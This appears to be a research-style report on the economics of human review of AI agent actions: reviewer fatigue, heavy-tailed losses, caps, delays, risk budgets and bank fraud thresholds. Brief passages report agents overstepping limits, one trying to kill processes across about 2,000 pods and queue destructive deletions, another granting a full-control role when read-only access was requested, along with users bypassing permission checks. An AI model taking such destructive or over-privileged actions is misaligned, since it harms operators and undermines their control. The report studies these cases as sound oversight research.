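Even a little fatigue can change which actions the company should review. At 1,000 reviews a month, the reviewer handles about 50 actions a day, with a combined expected loss of $1,670. If she catches 60% of errors, checking one more average supplier payment saves an expected $2.40. But if that extra check lowers her catch rate for the day by just 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss on the other actions rises by $3.34. Reviewing the costliest actions first each day limits this damage at no extra cost, as long as the payments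 can wait a few hours.

### Models that track a tiring reviewer

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON and the idea of a workload limit to DeCCaF, which treats each expert's error rate as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, which decides whether a classifier or a person should label each image. FALCON models the person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, then falling along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. On one set of images, the classifier is right 65% of the time, while the simulated person starts at 70–90% and can fall to 40–50%. Overall accuracy can therefore improve if FALCON saves the person for hard cases and relies more on the classifier as the person tires.

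FALCON also limits how much of the person's time it uses. During training, a penalty on referrals rises whenever the person gets too many cases, which is another way to work out how much benefit a referral must bring to justify the person's attention. However the work was divided, FALCON outperformed four methods that treat the person's accuracy as constant. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the simulated people tired in the way FALCON was designed to handle.

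Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, modelled experts more realistically. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over time and can update from recent results. They tested it on recorded photograph labels from three people whose accuracy drifted. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance. The system can observe an expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases, it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

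Tiredness can also raise the false-rejection rate. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. For supplier payments, an 11-point rise in *f* would add about $2.20 to the cost of each review.

### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

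Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged the result in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. When people could take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many misses were hasty responses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied that people still often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct their answers. A company could hold each approved payment for a minute so the reviewer can correct a hasty approval.

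The 60% catch rate in the example comes from a test in which seven of 18 actions were wrong. If the company's reviewer checked all 3,000 payments and changes of bank details, only 0.5% would be wrong, so her catch rate could be much lower. Ranking helps here too, because it raises the share of errors to 1.2% in the top 1,000 reviews and 2.8% in the top 300. Those rates are still low, and searching pictures is a different task from checking invoices, so the company should measure its own catch rate.

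Checking less makes sense when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* models a checker who takes five minutes on average to find an error that would take ten minutes to fix now or ten hours to deal with later. This checker should stop checking if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the best amount of checking leaves errors in about 0.85% of drafts however accurate the drafter is, so a better drafter saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

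An experiment in the same paper tested how AI reviewers respond to a stated error rate, using 540 sessions. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any of nine figures in a financial brief. Its prompt counted each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the stated rate was accurate, the reviewer checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate. It checked every figure in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or higher. It rarely checked only some of the figures.

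In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong but the prompt put the rate at 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and errors remained in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it had the true rate. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The experiment tested only one model, which was given the checking times and losses in its prompt, and there were too few errors at low rates to test the low-prevalence effect. But it shows that an out-of-date error rate in an AI reviewer's prompt can cause losses much larger than the checking time saved.

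### Remedies

Sending fewer requests has the best theoretical support, but how the company reduces them matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group wrote standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Most of the rules told the agent to ask, and people approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The rules also didn't clearly save time once setup was included.

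A threshold that produces too many requests can also lead people to turn review off, which reduces the catch rate to zero regardless of what the formula predicted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval.

Batches let a reviewer compare related actions and avoid repeated interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing all the actions in a logical unit of work together. But a batch can be too large. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took 13.5% less time than waiting until the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This supports using moderate batches to save time, but the experiment doesn't establish that they raise the catch rate.

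Most of the evidence on rotation and breaks comes from other fields. Mou and colleagues draw on a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell during each working day and partly recovered after a midday break. The recovery was weaker towards the end of the week, so short breaks may not be enough. As Mitchell and colleagues propose, the company could rotate reviewers when they start to miss planted errors instead of after a fixed number of hours. Mitchell and colleagues warn, however, that records of missed errors can become a way to monitor employees. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. With only 50 hours available, 30 planted errors displace real reviews, which raises their cost from $90 to about $300.

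Approving a plan can save far more attention than any of these. A three-minute check of a plan for 20 payments takes nine seconds per payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action. But a plan to pay 20 suppliers won't reveal a wrong digit in an account number, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. Plan approval is best for catching misunderstandings about the goal, and changes of bank details should still get their own check. The company can measure how well plan approval works by planting errors in the plans, including some that appear only when the agent carries them out.

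## Very large and irreversible harms

Ranking reviews by the loss they prevent works only if the company knows *L*. The $50,000 for a wrong change of bank details is an average, and some averages depend on cases so rare that the company has probably never seen one. *L* is hard to estimate for these heavy-tailed losses. Very large harms also raise problems that a perfect estimate of *L* wouldn't solve.

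### When a few cases make up the average

The usual model of a heavy-tailed loss is the Pareto distribution. If *x*₀ is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

(*x*₀/*x*)ᵅ

The tail exponent, *α*, determines how quickly losses get rarer as they get larger. With a minimum loss of $100 and an exponent of 1.1, the median loss is about $188, but the mean is $1,100. Half of that mean comes from losses above about $100,000, and only one loss in 2,000 is that large.

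A record of 500 such losses has about a 78% chance of containing none above $100,000. Records without one average about $549, half the true figure, so a company relying on them would set the threshold for a $3 check at 0.55% instead of 0.27%. Records that do contain one can overstate the average, since a single loss of $1 million adds $2,000 to the average of 500. The company needs about 6,000 losses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one above $100,000, which would take 34 years at its present rate of wrong supplier payments.

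Small changes in the exponent hardly affect the typical loss but have a large effect on the mean:

| Tail exponent | Median | Mean | Threshold for a $3 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $159 | $300 | 1% |
| 1.2 | $178 | $600 | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | $188 | $1,100 | 0.27% |
| 1.05 | $194 | $2,100 | 0.14% |
| 1 | $200 | infinite | none |

At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite. The average of a real record is always finite, but it tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. If the mean is infinite and the reviewer catches every error, the basic rule requires the company to check every action at any price. If the reviewer misses some errors, the expected loss is infinite with or without the check, so the rule can't determine whether to check.

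The company can't easily tell which row of the table applies to it. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the Hill method, which estimates the exponent from only the largest losses, often the top 1–5%. In a record of 500 losses, that is at most 25. If the estimate were 1.1, the true exponent could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the mean could be $300 or infinite.

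One objection to infinite-mean models is that no company can lose an infinite amount, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but point out that these models often fit the data better and that capping them can give misleading answers. With a cap, the company's review threshold would depend on where it set the cap. At an exponent of 0.7, for instance, *L* is about $5,000 if losses stop at $1 million, $10,000 if they stop at $10 million and $21,000 if they stop at $100 million.

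### What real losses look like

Most estimates for cyber incidents put the exponent below 1. Chen and Wang cite studies that found 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) likewise found that losses from 2008 to 2020 appeared to have an infinite mean in nearly every business sector. Maillart and Sornette's early study, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), measured losses in stolen identities instead of dollars and found an exponent of about 0.7 for organizations of all types and sizes. At that exponent, doubling the period multiplies the total number of stolen identities by about 2.7.

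Some evidence counts against infinite-mean models. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed cybercrime complaints and got figures equivalent to exponents of 1.24 for all complaints and 1.23 for fraud alone, which give a finite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) found that infinite-mean models fitted its examples better overall, but noted that nobody can be certain that any real data set came from such a model.

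Banks' operational losses, which include fraud, processing mistakes and system failures, are close to the boundary. In a 2004 study that Chen and Wang cite, the exponents for eight lines of banking business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two clearly. According to Financial IT, a trade publication, the ten largest losses in an industry database made up 29% of the total in 2021. The average loss that year was about €237,000, which implies those ten were among roughly 86,000 events.

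Evidence on software failures is thinner. Chen and Wang cite research in which cost overruns on IT projects had exponents of 1 or less, but an overrun is a different kind of loss from a failure in a running system. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026), which covers 79 banks, reports that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled in 2025, though total losses fell to a five-year low.

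The size of extreme losses can change within a few years. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the 90th-percentile loss from system intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, while the same figure for ransomware rose from $5 million to $27.6 million. Across all reported incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million. Both figures come from public records, which omit unreported incidents and most indirect costs.

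Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for dollar losses caused by AI agents. These figures are a reasonable guide for an agent with broad access to live systems, because it can do much of the damage that an intruder with the same login could do. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The figures are a poor guide for the refund agent if its software caps refunds at what the customer paid. The largest possible loss is then known, and a few hundred past mistakes are enough to estimate the average loss.

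### Losses that end the company

The average loss is a reliable guide only if the company can survive long enough for losses to average out. Suppose 98% of wrong changes of bank details cost $10,000 and the other 2% cost $2,010,000. The average is still $50,000, so the basic rule gives the same threshold as before. But if the company has only $1.5 million in reserve, one of the large losses would bankrupt it. Without any review, the chance of such a loss is about 4.7% a year, or 38% over ten years. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lowers the ten-year chance to 17%, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, lowers it only to 34%.

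Bankruptcy from a single incident isn't far-fetched. Cyentia Institute reports that the top 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue.

Treating bankruptcy as infinitely bad doesn't help, because almost any action has some tiny chance of causing it, so the company would have to stop work. Limiting the chance of bankruptcy is more practical. To keep that chance below 0.1% a year here, a reviewer would have to catch 98% of the errors, far more than reviewers caught in the experiments.

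Running many agents spreads the risk less if they share a model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated customer-service agents and calculated how much capital each needed to cover a very bad outcome. A single agent needed $2,245. Each agent needed $153 in a group of 256 that failed independently, but $782 in a group of 256 built on one model, because one attack could affect many of them at once. These figures are illustrative and don't come from real agents.

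### When waiting is better than deciding

Some harms are modest but permanent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), studied whether to build on a natural area when people would later learn more about its value. Building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. They showed that even someone who cares only about average outcomes should count this loss against building.

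The same reasoning applies to deletion. Say an agent proposes to delete old supplier records, which would save $600 in storage over the next year. There is a 2% chance that the company will need the records for a dispute worth $10,000, and it will know within a month whether it does. The table compares each choice with keeping the records all year.

| Choice | Not needed (98%) | Needed (2%) | Average |
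|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $600 | −$9,400 | $400 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $550 | $0 | $539 |
| Keep the records | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is worth $139 more than deleting the records now. Deleting now is better than keeping them, so a comparison that left out waiting would favour deletion. An approval gate wouldn't gain the extra $139, because a reviewer today would know no more about the dispute than the agent does.

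Waiting is worthwhile only if the company will learn something in the meantime. If it learns nothing in a month, deleting then would be worth $350 on average, $50 less than deleting now. Waiting can also close off options. For example, the company might lose a supplier if it holds a payment for a month.

### When nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe

If an agent has access to a company's source code and a leak would cost $20 million, a $3 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak per action is above about one in 6.7 million. After 100,000 actions without a leak, the company can be 95% confident only that the chance is below one in 33,000, so the expected loss could still be as high as $600 per action. The company would need 20 million leak-free actions to show that the check isn't worth $3.

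In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how limited data can make this problem worse. When people are unsure how widely outcomes can vary, their forecasts give extreme outcomes a higher probability. If they are also risk-averse enough, there can be no limit to how much they should give up to avoid a catastrophe. Similarly, in the Pareto example, if a company is 99% sure the exponent is 1.3 and gives a 1% chance to 0.9, that 1% is enough to make its expected loss infinite.

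William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result requires strong assumptions. Extreme outcomes must be likely enough, people must be very averse to risk, and society must be unable to learn and act in time. A company with an AI agent can most easily change the last assumption, by limiting what the agent can do and leaving enough time to stop a mistake before the damage is complete.

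### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't found

A developer can try to estimate the chance of a rare failure from near misses. In a method published by Jones and colleagues in 2025, testers score how close a model comes to failing on each test input. They plot the highest scores against their rarity, fit a straight line and extend it to the much larger number of inputs the model will receive in use.

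The extended line can be badly wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all 11 models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

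They therefore trained the models to make the forecast more accurate. Each training step splits a set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this method cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training aimed only at lowering the risk. In a grid world with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to improve the agent's results.

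A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed a safeguard against this and kept the same split of tasks throughout, the forecast error fell, but the model's highest chance of leaking the password on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, the worst-case risk fell sharply.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new task sets and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Better forecasts would help a company estimate *p* for rare failures, but they don't show how large the loss from a failure would be.

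### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Banks have also long used value at risk, which is the smallest loss among those cases. The table applies both measures to a wrong change of bank details.

| | Every loss equal | Rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Possible losses | $50,000 | $10,000 (98%) or $2,010,000 (2%) |
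| Average | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | $50,000 | $810,000 |

In the last column, the worst 5% of mistakes includes the 2% of all mistakes that cost $2,010,000 each and another 3% that cost $10,000 each, for an average of $810,000. Value at risk excludes the large losses and makes the more dangerous pattern look five times safer.

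In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with no controls, the 99% value at risk was about $17,000 per session and the conditional value at risk was about $166,000. As they added review and ways to undo damage, value at risk fell below their limit of $2,500, but conditional value at risk never did.

The company has to choose the right period over which to measure conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a single change with a 0.2% chance of being wrong, those cases include every mistake and many correct changes, so the average is $2,000 whether every loss is equal or a few are very large. Over a year of unreviewed changes, it is about $300,000 if losses are equal and nearly $2 million if a few are very large. Chatrath and colleagues include an optional limit on conditional value at risk in their search for the cheapest oversight policy.

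Conditional value at risk accounts for a known tail of large losses, but it can't make up for missing data. For a Pareto loss with an exponent of 1.1, it is 11 times the value at risk. With an exponent of 1.05 it is 21 times, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Estimates of it from a record with no very large losses will therefore be too low, as will estimates of *L*.

### Planning for the worst case

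A stricter rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is little help when every option has a terrible worst outcome. For example, a payment could go to a thief, but refusing it could leave the fire alarm contractor unpaid and the building unprotected. The rule also treats a one-in-a-billion disaster the same as a one-in-ten disaster.

A more useful version considers the worst case within a plausible range. If the company thinks the error rate for bank details is between 0.01% and 1%, the expected loss per change is between $5 and $500. A $3 check by a good reviewer is worthwhile across the whole range.

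The range should include cases where several things go wrong together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack makes errors more frequent, larger and harder to reverse. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. A moderate attack on every weakness at once exceeded all of their risk limits, while most attacks on a single weakness did not.

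### Why approval leaves most of the tail

Mandatory human review is a common response to irreversible actions. One problem is that it also covers trivial ones, such as emails confirming refunds.

More seriously, review removes only the errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who stops 14% of wrong actions, whatever their size, leaves 86% of the very large losses. The table compares reviewers with a control that caps the loss from any single action at $10,000. It gives the average cost of an error when the minimum loss is $100.

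| Control | Average, exponent 1.1 | Errors that cost over $100,000 | Average, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,100 | 1 in 2,000 | infinite |
| Reviewer who catches 14% | $946 | 1 in 2,300 | infinite |
| Reviewer who catches 60% | $440 | 1 in 5,000 | infinite |
| $10,000 cap | $469 | none | $1,094 |
| $10,000 cap and 14% reviewer | $403 | none | $941 |

The cap lowers the average loss about as much as a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, and it affects fewer than one error in 100 when the exponent is 1.1. It also makes the average loss finite when the exponent is 0.7, which no reviewer who misses some of the large errors can do.

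Nagaraj and Lee make a similar argument with conditional value at risk, here the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions. If a session has a 0.59% chance of an irreversible loss of at least $50,000, this average is at least about $30,000. They prove that no amount of review or undoing can bring it within a $2,500 limit, but the proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action at all. They acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers sometimes can. A reviewer who stops 14% of these actions would lower the minimum average to about $26,000, and one who stops 92% would lower it to the limit.

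A low failure rate can still produce many irreversible losses when agents run many sessions. In one simulation, review still left a 0.066% chance of an irreversible loss per session. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 losses annually.

### Bans, caps and delays

A categorical prohibition suits actions that the agent never needs to take. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish it from a very high price, which someone with a large enough budget can still pay. The strongest form is to withhold the permission, so that an agent with no login for the payroll database, for example, can't delete it. A ban that relies on software to recognize the forbidden action fails when the software misses it. Anthropic reports that an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Auto mode caught this, but a hard limit on which roles the agent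 could grant would not have depended on a classifier.

Users can also turn off such protections. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

If the company needs the action, it can limit its size instead. For example, it could cap total payments to each newly changed account at $50,000 until someone has confirmed the details with the supplier. In the pattern with rare large losses, this lowers the average loss from $50,000 to $10,800, and the expected loss per change from $100 to $21.60. No single mistake can then bankrupt the company. The cap must apply to the total, because otherwise the agent could make 40 payments of $50,000. Someone also has to handle large legitimate payments separately, which costs up to *B* each.

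Delays and undo reduce the loss after a mistake. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold the first payment to a new account for two days while it notifies the supplier at the old address. If half of the wrong account changes are discovered during the hold, it prevents as much loss as a reviewer who catches half of them, and it doesn't depend on a tired person noticing a problem in a prompt. Neither control works for leaked secrets, since nobody can make the recipient forget them. The company has to prevent the leak or limit how much data the agent can reach instead.

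### Charging agents for irreversible authority

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging each action a toll before it runs. The toll is the risk of carrying out the action minus the risk of a safer default, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of sending it. The contract fixes the default in advance, so an operator can't pick one that makes the toll look small.

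Chen proves that an action has a positive toll if it can cause a larger loss than its default and no later step can fully make up the difference. The total capital requirement rises only if a newly allowed action is riskier than the riskiest one already allowed. This is a weakness for a company worried about ruin, because capital defined this way covers only the worst action and leaves out the chance that two actions both go wrong.

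The tolls can also prevent an agent from avoiding a toll by splitting up a payment. Each toll depends on the total exposure so far, so five payments of $1,000 incur the same total toll as one of $5,000. This works only within an account or category that the software tracks as a whole.

In a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen gives the agent a fixed budget of risk capital and deducts a cautious reserve for each action. When the budget is too low for an action, the software substitutes the safe default or asks a person. The table shows results from five simulated customer-service cases, in which refusing a legitimate request also counts as a loss. The middle column weights actions by how serious they are.

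| Control | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and about halved the loss. The fixed cap had little effect here, but the simulation has no rare, enormous losses for it to limit.

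A second test used 360 recorded attempts by language models to work on a database. With a budget of up to 6,250, the software never allowed a destructive action such as deleting a table. At 6,500, the agent had enough to pay for such actions, so the software allowed them in 53% of attempts, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. A company that never wants its agent to delete a table should remove that permission, whatever the budget.

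If the reserves are well calibrated, the budget also guarantees that total losses stay within total reserves with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Like value at risk, this guarantee puts no limit on losses in the other 5% of cases. Chen's preferred risk measure gives more weight to large losses by averaging an exponential function of the loss. But for a Pareto loss with no upper limit, that average is infinite at every exponent, so the company would still need a hard cap on the loss before it could calculate the toll.

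## How banks set thresholds for fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks have faced the company's problem for decades, with far more payments and far more people trying to cheat. Their software picks out suspicious payments and passes them to analysts as alerts. Large banks usually run one system for fraud and another for money laundering, and set the thresholds for the two systems in very different ways.

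A fraud system scores a payment within about a second, using factors such as the amount, the customer's past spending and the device. It then approves the payment, declines it or raises an alert. An analyst reviews the alert, may phone the customer, and either closes the case or blocks the card. If the payment has already gone through, the review protects only later payments. The bank knows how much money is at stake, and it usually learns whether its decision was right because customers notice missing money.

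An anti-money-laundering system looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as a small shop that deposits more cash than it could plausibly earn. An analyst closes each alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. The payments have usually gone through by then. The harm falls on victims of the crimes behind the money, so the bank itself has lost nothing, and it seldom hears what became of its report. The bank therefore can't observe the model's *L* and can rarely check its estimates of *p*.

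### A fraud threshold for each amount

Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial, applies Elkan's method to card payments. It assumes that accepting a fraudulent payment of amount *A* costs the operator *A* plus €20 for investigation, customer support and damage to its reputation. Refusing an honest payment costs €10 in support and lost customers, plus the 2% commission the operator would have earned. In the model's terms, *L* is *A* + 20 and *B* is 10 + 0.02*A*. Without an analyst, the operator should decline a payment when the chance of fraud is above *B*/(*L* + *B*), which is:

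(10 + 0.02*A*)/(30 + 1.02*A*)

The last column of the table adds a perfect analyst whose check costs €3.

| Amount | Decline without an analyst | Send to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | above 25% | 10% to 71% |
| €100 | above 9.1% | 2.5% to 75% |
| €1,000 | above 2.9% | 0.3% to 90% |
| €10,000 | above 2.1% | 0.03% to 98.6% |

Among €1,000 payments right at the 2.9% threshold, the operator turns away 34 honest customers for every fraud it stops. The thresholds depend heavily on the €10 cost assigned to a refusal, which is a guess about how many people take their business elsewhere. If the true figure were €50, the threshold for a €100 payment would rise from 9.1% to 30%.

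Probabl tested several policies on half of a set of 284,807 card payments made over two days, 492 of them fraudulent.

| Policy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | €216,525 |
| Decline above 50% | €235,235 |
| Decline above 3%, the best single threshold on the other half | €238,123 |
| Threshold for each amount | €237,032 |
| Threshold for each amount, after recalibration | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge | €251,032 |

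Most of the gain comes from having a fraud score at all. Thresholds that vary with the amount did worse than the best single threshold until Probabl recalibrated the score. They then beat it by only €465, which one large fraud could cancel. In the company's case, separate thresholds halved costs compared with the best single threshold. The gain was probably smaller for card payments because the card model gives most of them a very low chance of fraud, so moving the threshold between 2% and 33% changes few decisions. Before building a more elaborate rule, the company can count how many of its actions would get a different decision.

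### Few analysts and late answers

Analysts can check only some of the alerts, and the bank learns about many other frauds only when customers complain. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements, so these later reports are also incomplete. It summarizes the card-fraud work of Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who designed a system for these conditions.

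Their system learns from both sources. Analysts' answers arrive quickly and reveal new kinds of fraud, but they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. Late answers cover ordinary payments too, but they describe the fraud of some weeks ago. If analysts check 100 payments a day and the bank processes 100,000, pooling the two would bury the analysts' answers among a thousand times as many older ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on each source and combined the results. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same design, with a weight *w* between zero and one:

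score = *w* × feedback classifier + (1 − *w*) × delayed classifier

With *w* at 0.5, a payment that scores 60% on recent feedback and 10% on older records gets a combined score of 35%, which is below a 50% alert threshold. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could raise *w* to 0.9, which would raise the score to 55% and trigger an alert.

Late complaints can also make the error rate look too low. Suppose the company looks at last month's unreviewed supplier payments and finds that 0.1% were wrong, below the 0.15% threshold. If suppliers take two months to notice the other half of the errors, the true rate is 0.2% and the payments need review. The company should calculate error rates only from payments old enough for most complaints to have arrived.

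### Matching alerts to analysts

DeCCaF, the system with workload limits that Turan drew on, assigns alerts to analysts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly, and it can learn this even if only one analyst reviewed each past case. An optimizer then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, aiming for the most correct decisions within each analyst's workload limit. Training gives more weight to the more costly kind of mistake.

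Assigning a batch of cases together matters when several cases would benefit from the same analyst. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If the software gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.8.

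Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, then nine simulated analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts. In the main version, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. In the table, accepting a fraudulent application costs $1,000, so a wrongful rejection costs $57. The table's results are for the version in which the first model flagged 5% of honest applications.

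| Who decides | Average cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | $4,790 |
| Classifier alone | $4,580 |
| Random assignment | $4,000 |
| Best available analyst, one case at a time | $3,630 |
| DeCCaF | $3,400 |

The cost of rejecting everything implies that about 84 of every 100 alerts concerned honest applicants. Across six versions of the test with different costs and alert rates, DeCCaF lowered the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with assigning cases one at a time. In one version, it did no better than random assignment, because wrongful rejections had such a low cost that the model's estimates of who would be right were worse than guessing.

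The test used simulated analysts whose error rates followed a formula based on the details of each application. Real analysts are probably harder to predict, so the saving could be smaller. The test also fixed the share of alerts that went to people, so it can't show how many alerts are worth a person's time.

Alves and colleagues point out that if the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her record will look worse than the other analysts'. The company would have the same problem. Alves and colleagues suggest sometimes assigning cases at random, which allows a fair comparison and provides new data on how each analyst's accuracy is changing.

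### Fraud limits in EU payment law

EU law normally requires two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip the second proof for low-risk payments if its measured fraud rate is within a set limit, which is lower for larger payments. The table shows each limit multiplied by the largest payment it covers.

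| Payment up to | Card fraud limit | Expected loss | Credit transfer fraud limit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

For cards, the first two limits allow about the same expected loss. The third is much stricter, since a limit of 0.026% would keep the expected loss on a €500 payment at €0.13.

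Whether the limit should fall as payments get larger depends on what the extra step costs the provider. Suppose one honest customer in 50 gives up when asked for a code, and the provider earns 2% of each payment. The step then costs the provider an average of 4 cents on a €100 payment and 20 cents on a €500 one. If the code stops all fraud and the provider bears the loss, asking for it is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.04%, whatever the amount. The limit should fall with the amount only if the cost of asking rises more slowly than the payment, or if regulators worry more about one large loss than several small ones.

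The expected losses in the table assume that an exempt payment is as risky as the provider's average payment, which may be wrong. According to the European Banking Authority's answer *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, providers calculate one rate for all remote card payments, not one for each range of amounts. A provider with a rate of 0.10% can therefore exempt only card payments up to €100. The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over 90 days, and both include payments that customers confirmed with a code.

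A provider's overall fraud rate can be within the legal limit even when the rate on its exempt payments is much higher. Suppose a provider exempts a fifth of its card payments by value and loses 0.15% of that money to fraud, compared with 0.03% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.054%, so it may exempt payments up to €250, even though it loses about €0.38 on average to fraud on an exempt payment of that size. The provider must record fraud under each exemption separately, so it and its regulator can see the problem, but the legal limit applies only to the overall rate.

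The regulation does guard against other weaknesses. The provider must check each exempt payment for signs of fraud such as unusual spending, malware or a high-risk location, and auditors must examine its model and fraud rates every year. If its fraud rate exceeds the limit, the provider must tell the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it loses the exemption until it has had a quarter within the limit. An AI agent could gain permission to act without human review in the same way, and lose it automatically, even if its bad results might be due to chance.

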